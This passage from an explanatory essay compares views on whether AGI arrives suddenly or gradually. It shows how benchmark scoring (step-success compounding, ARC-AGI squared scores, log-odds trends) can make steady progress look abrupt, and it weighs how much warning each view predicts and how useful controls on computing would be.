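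But Sutskever expects its effects to be more gradual than Byrnes does. He imagines something like a very bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and has to learn each job by trial and error. He thinks that even a company that sold nothing while working on superintelligence would release the result in stages. Competitors wouldn't know how the new system worked, but they would know that "something different is possible" and start looking for it. He expects several such systems to appear at about the same time and specialize in different kinds of work.

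In the interview, Patel describes how even this could happen suddenly. Copies of one model could learn thousands of jobs at once and then combine what they had learned, which people can't do. The model might become superintelligent in practice without any improvement in its learning method. Sutskever agrees that very fast economic growth is possible, but he thinks it's hard to predict how fast because the world is so large and complex.

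### Steady improvement

Some participants in LessWrong discussions reject the second claim. One argues that learning from few examples is a matter of degree, and that language models are worse than the most capable people in many specific ways but are improving in all of them. He doubts anyone could easily find a kind of task where models haven't been getting better. Another challenges skeptics to design a test that AI can't pass without a major new idea, saying that models keep reaching the top scores on tests people design for this purpose.

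One reply to that challenge is that researchers prefer tests with easily checked answers, and developers can also train models most easily on those tasks. This fits the pattern in the nine cases. Steady progress on such tests is therefore weaker evidence about work whose answers can't be checked quickly.

Steady improvement in ability could still have sudden consequences. The commenter who sees the gap as a matter of degree also expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people in every area. If automation sped up research enough, AI could progress very quickly while people still generalized better.

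### When the scoring creates the jump

Sudden rises in benchmark scores look like evidence for abrupt progress, but some scoring methods turn gradual improvement into a jump. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the AI has to get every one right, and its chance of success on each step is *p*. If mistakes are independent, its chance of finishing is

$$P = p^{20}$$

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
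|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 67% |

On a test that counts only finished tasks, scores would stay near zero at first and then rise rapidly. But raising the success rate of each step from 80% to 98% means cutting errors tenfold, from 20% to 2%. On the average trend for robots, that takes about 4,200 times as much data. So even a score that rises steeply as each step becomes more reliable can take years to improve.

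ARC-AGI-3's squared score has a similar effect. An agent that needs 10 times as many actions as a person scores 1%. If it halves that multiple to 5, its score rises to 4%. Halving it again to 2.5 raises the score to 16%, and a third halving to 1.25 raises it to 64%. The agent improves by the same proportion each time, but most of the gain in points comes from the last halving.

Some apparent jumps in scores can disappear on a log-odds scale. On ARC-AGI-2, o3 scored 3% in May 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% late that year, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% in July 2026. In log-odds, each rise is about 3.0, and they took roughly six and eight months. The pattern depends on which systems we choose, and o3's 3% may be noise. Still, these results are compatible with fast, fairly even progress.

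The scoring doesn't explain the whole jump, however. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in May 2026, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September in the Standard harness. Because the scoring squares efficiency, agents that finished every level would get these scores by taking about 15 and 1.3 times as many actions as people. That would be a twelvefold improvement in four months. The earlier models had mostly got stuck, not just played slowly, so underlying ability had clearly jumped too.

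Small networks can also abruptly change how they solve a problem, as in grokking. But neither grokking nor Astra's score shows that one discovery would improve everything at once. An abrupt gain on one kind of task is much weaker evidence for that than simultaneous gains on many unrelated tasks that developers hadn't trained the system to do.

### Warning and control over computing

The five views lead to different expectations about how much notice people would get and whether governments could slow AI by controlling large data centers.

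| View | Advance warning | Controls on computing | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: one cheap, undiscovered method | Almost none | Little use once the method is known | Language models that run a company without help, or a new method that is useful for years but stays below human level |
| Bouchard: six unsolved problems | Visible progress on each problem | Less urgent, because scaling won't produce AGI | Current methods that solve most of the six within a few years |
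| Knoche: several costly parts | Uneven, as the parts arrive | Useful for training, less so for finished models | A small training run that matches the largest ones across many fields |
| Sutskever: a new principle | Some, through gradual release | More useful against the largest systems than against the discovery | Reliable generalization from more scale alone |
| Steady improvement | Trends that people can follow | Useful while the best models need large data centers | A long stall on unfamiliar tasks, or a new method far above the trend |

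Byrnes estimates that once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, so watching a few giant data centers would help only slightly. He also doubts that its inventors would release early versions, because engineers' time would be better spent improving the model, and cheap training would leave little need for revenue. One group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could deliberately go slowly, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

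Sutskever distinguishes the computing needed to find a method from the computing needed to use it at full scale. Researchers trained AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, on two GPUs, and no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Limits on computing might therefore not prevent a discovery but still slow down anyone using it to build the most powerful system. If Knoche is right, these limits would have a different weak point, because a model that took a data center to train might run on a home computer if somebody copied it.

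Byrnes's view predicts the least warning and is the hardest to test in advance. If he is right, the new method will look like an unimpressive laboratory demonstration until shortly before it matters, but observers would see much the same thing if no such method were near. His prediction that language models will never carry out large projects on their own, whatever developers add to them, is easier to test.
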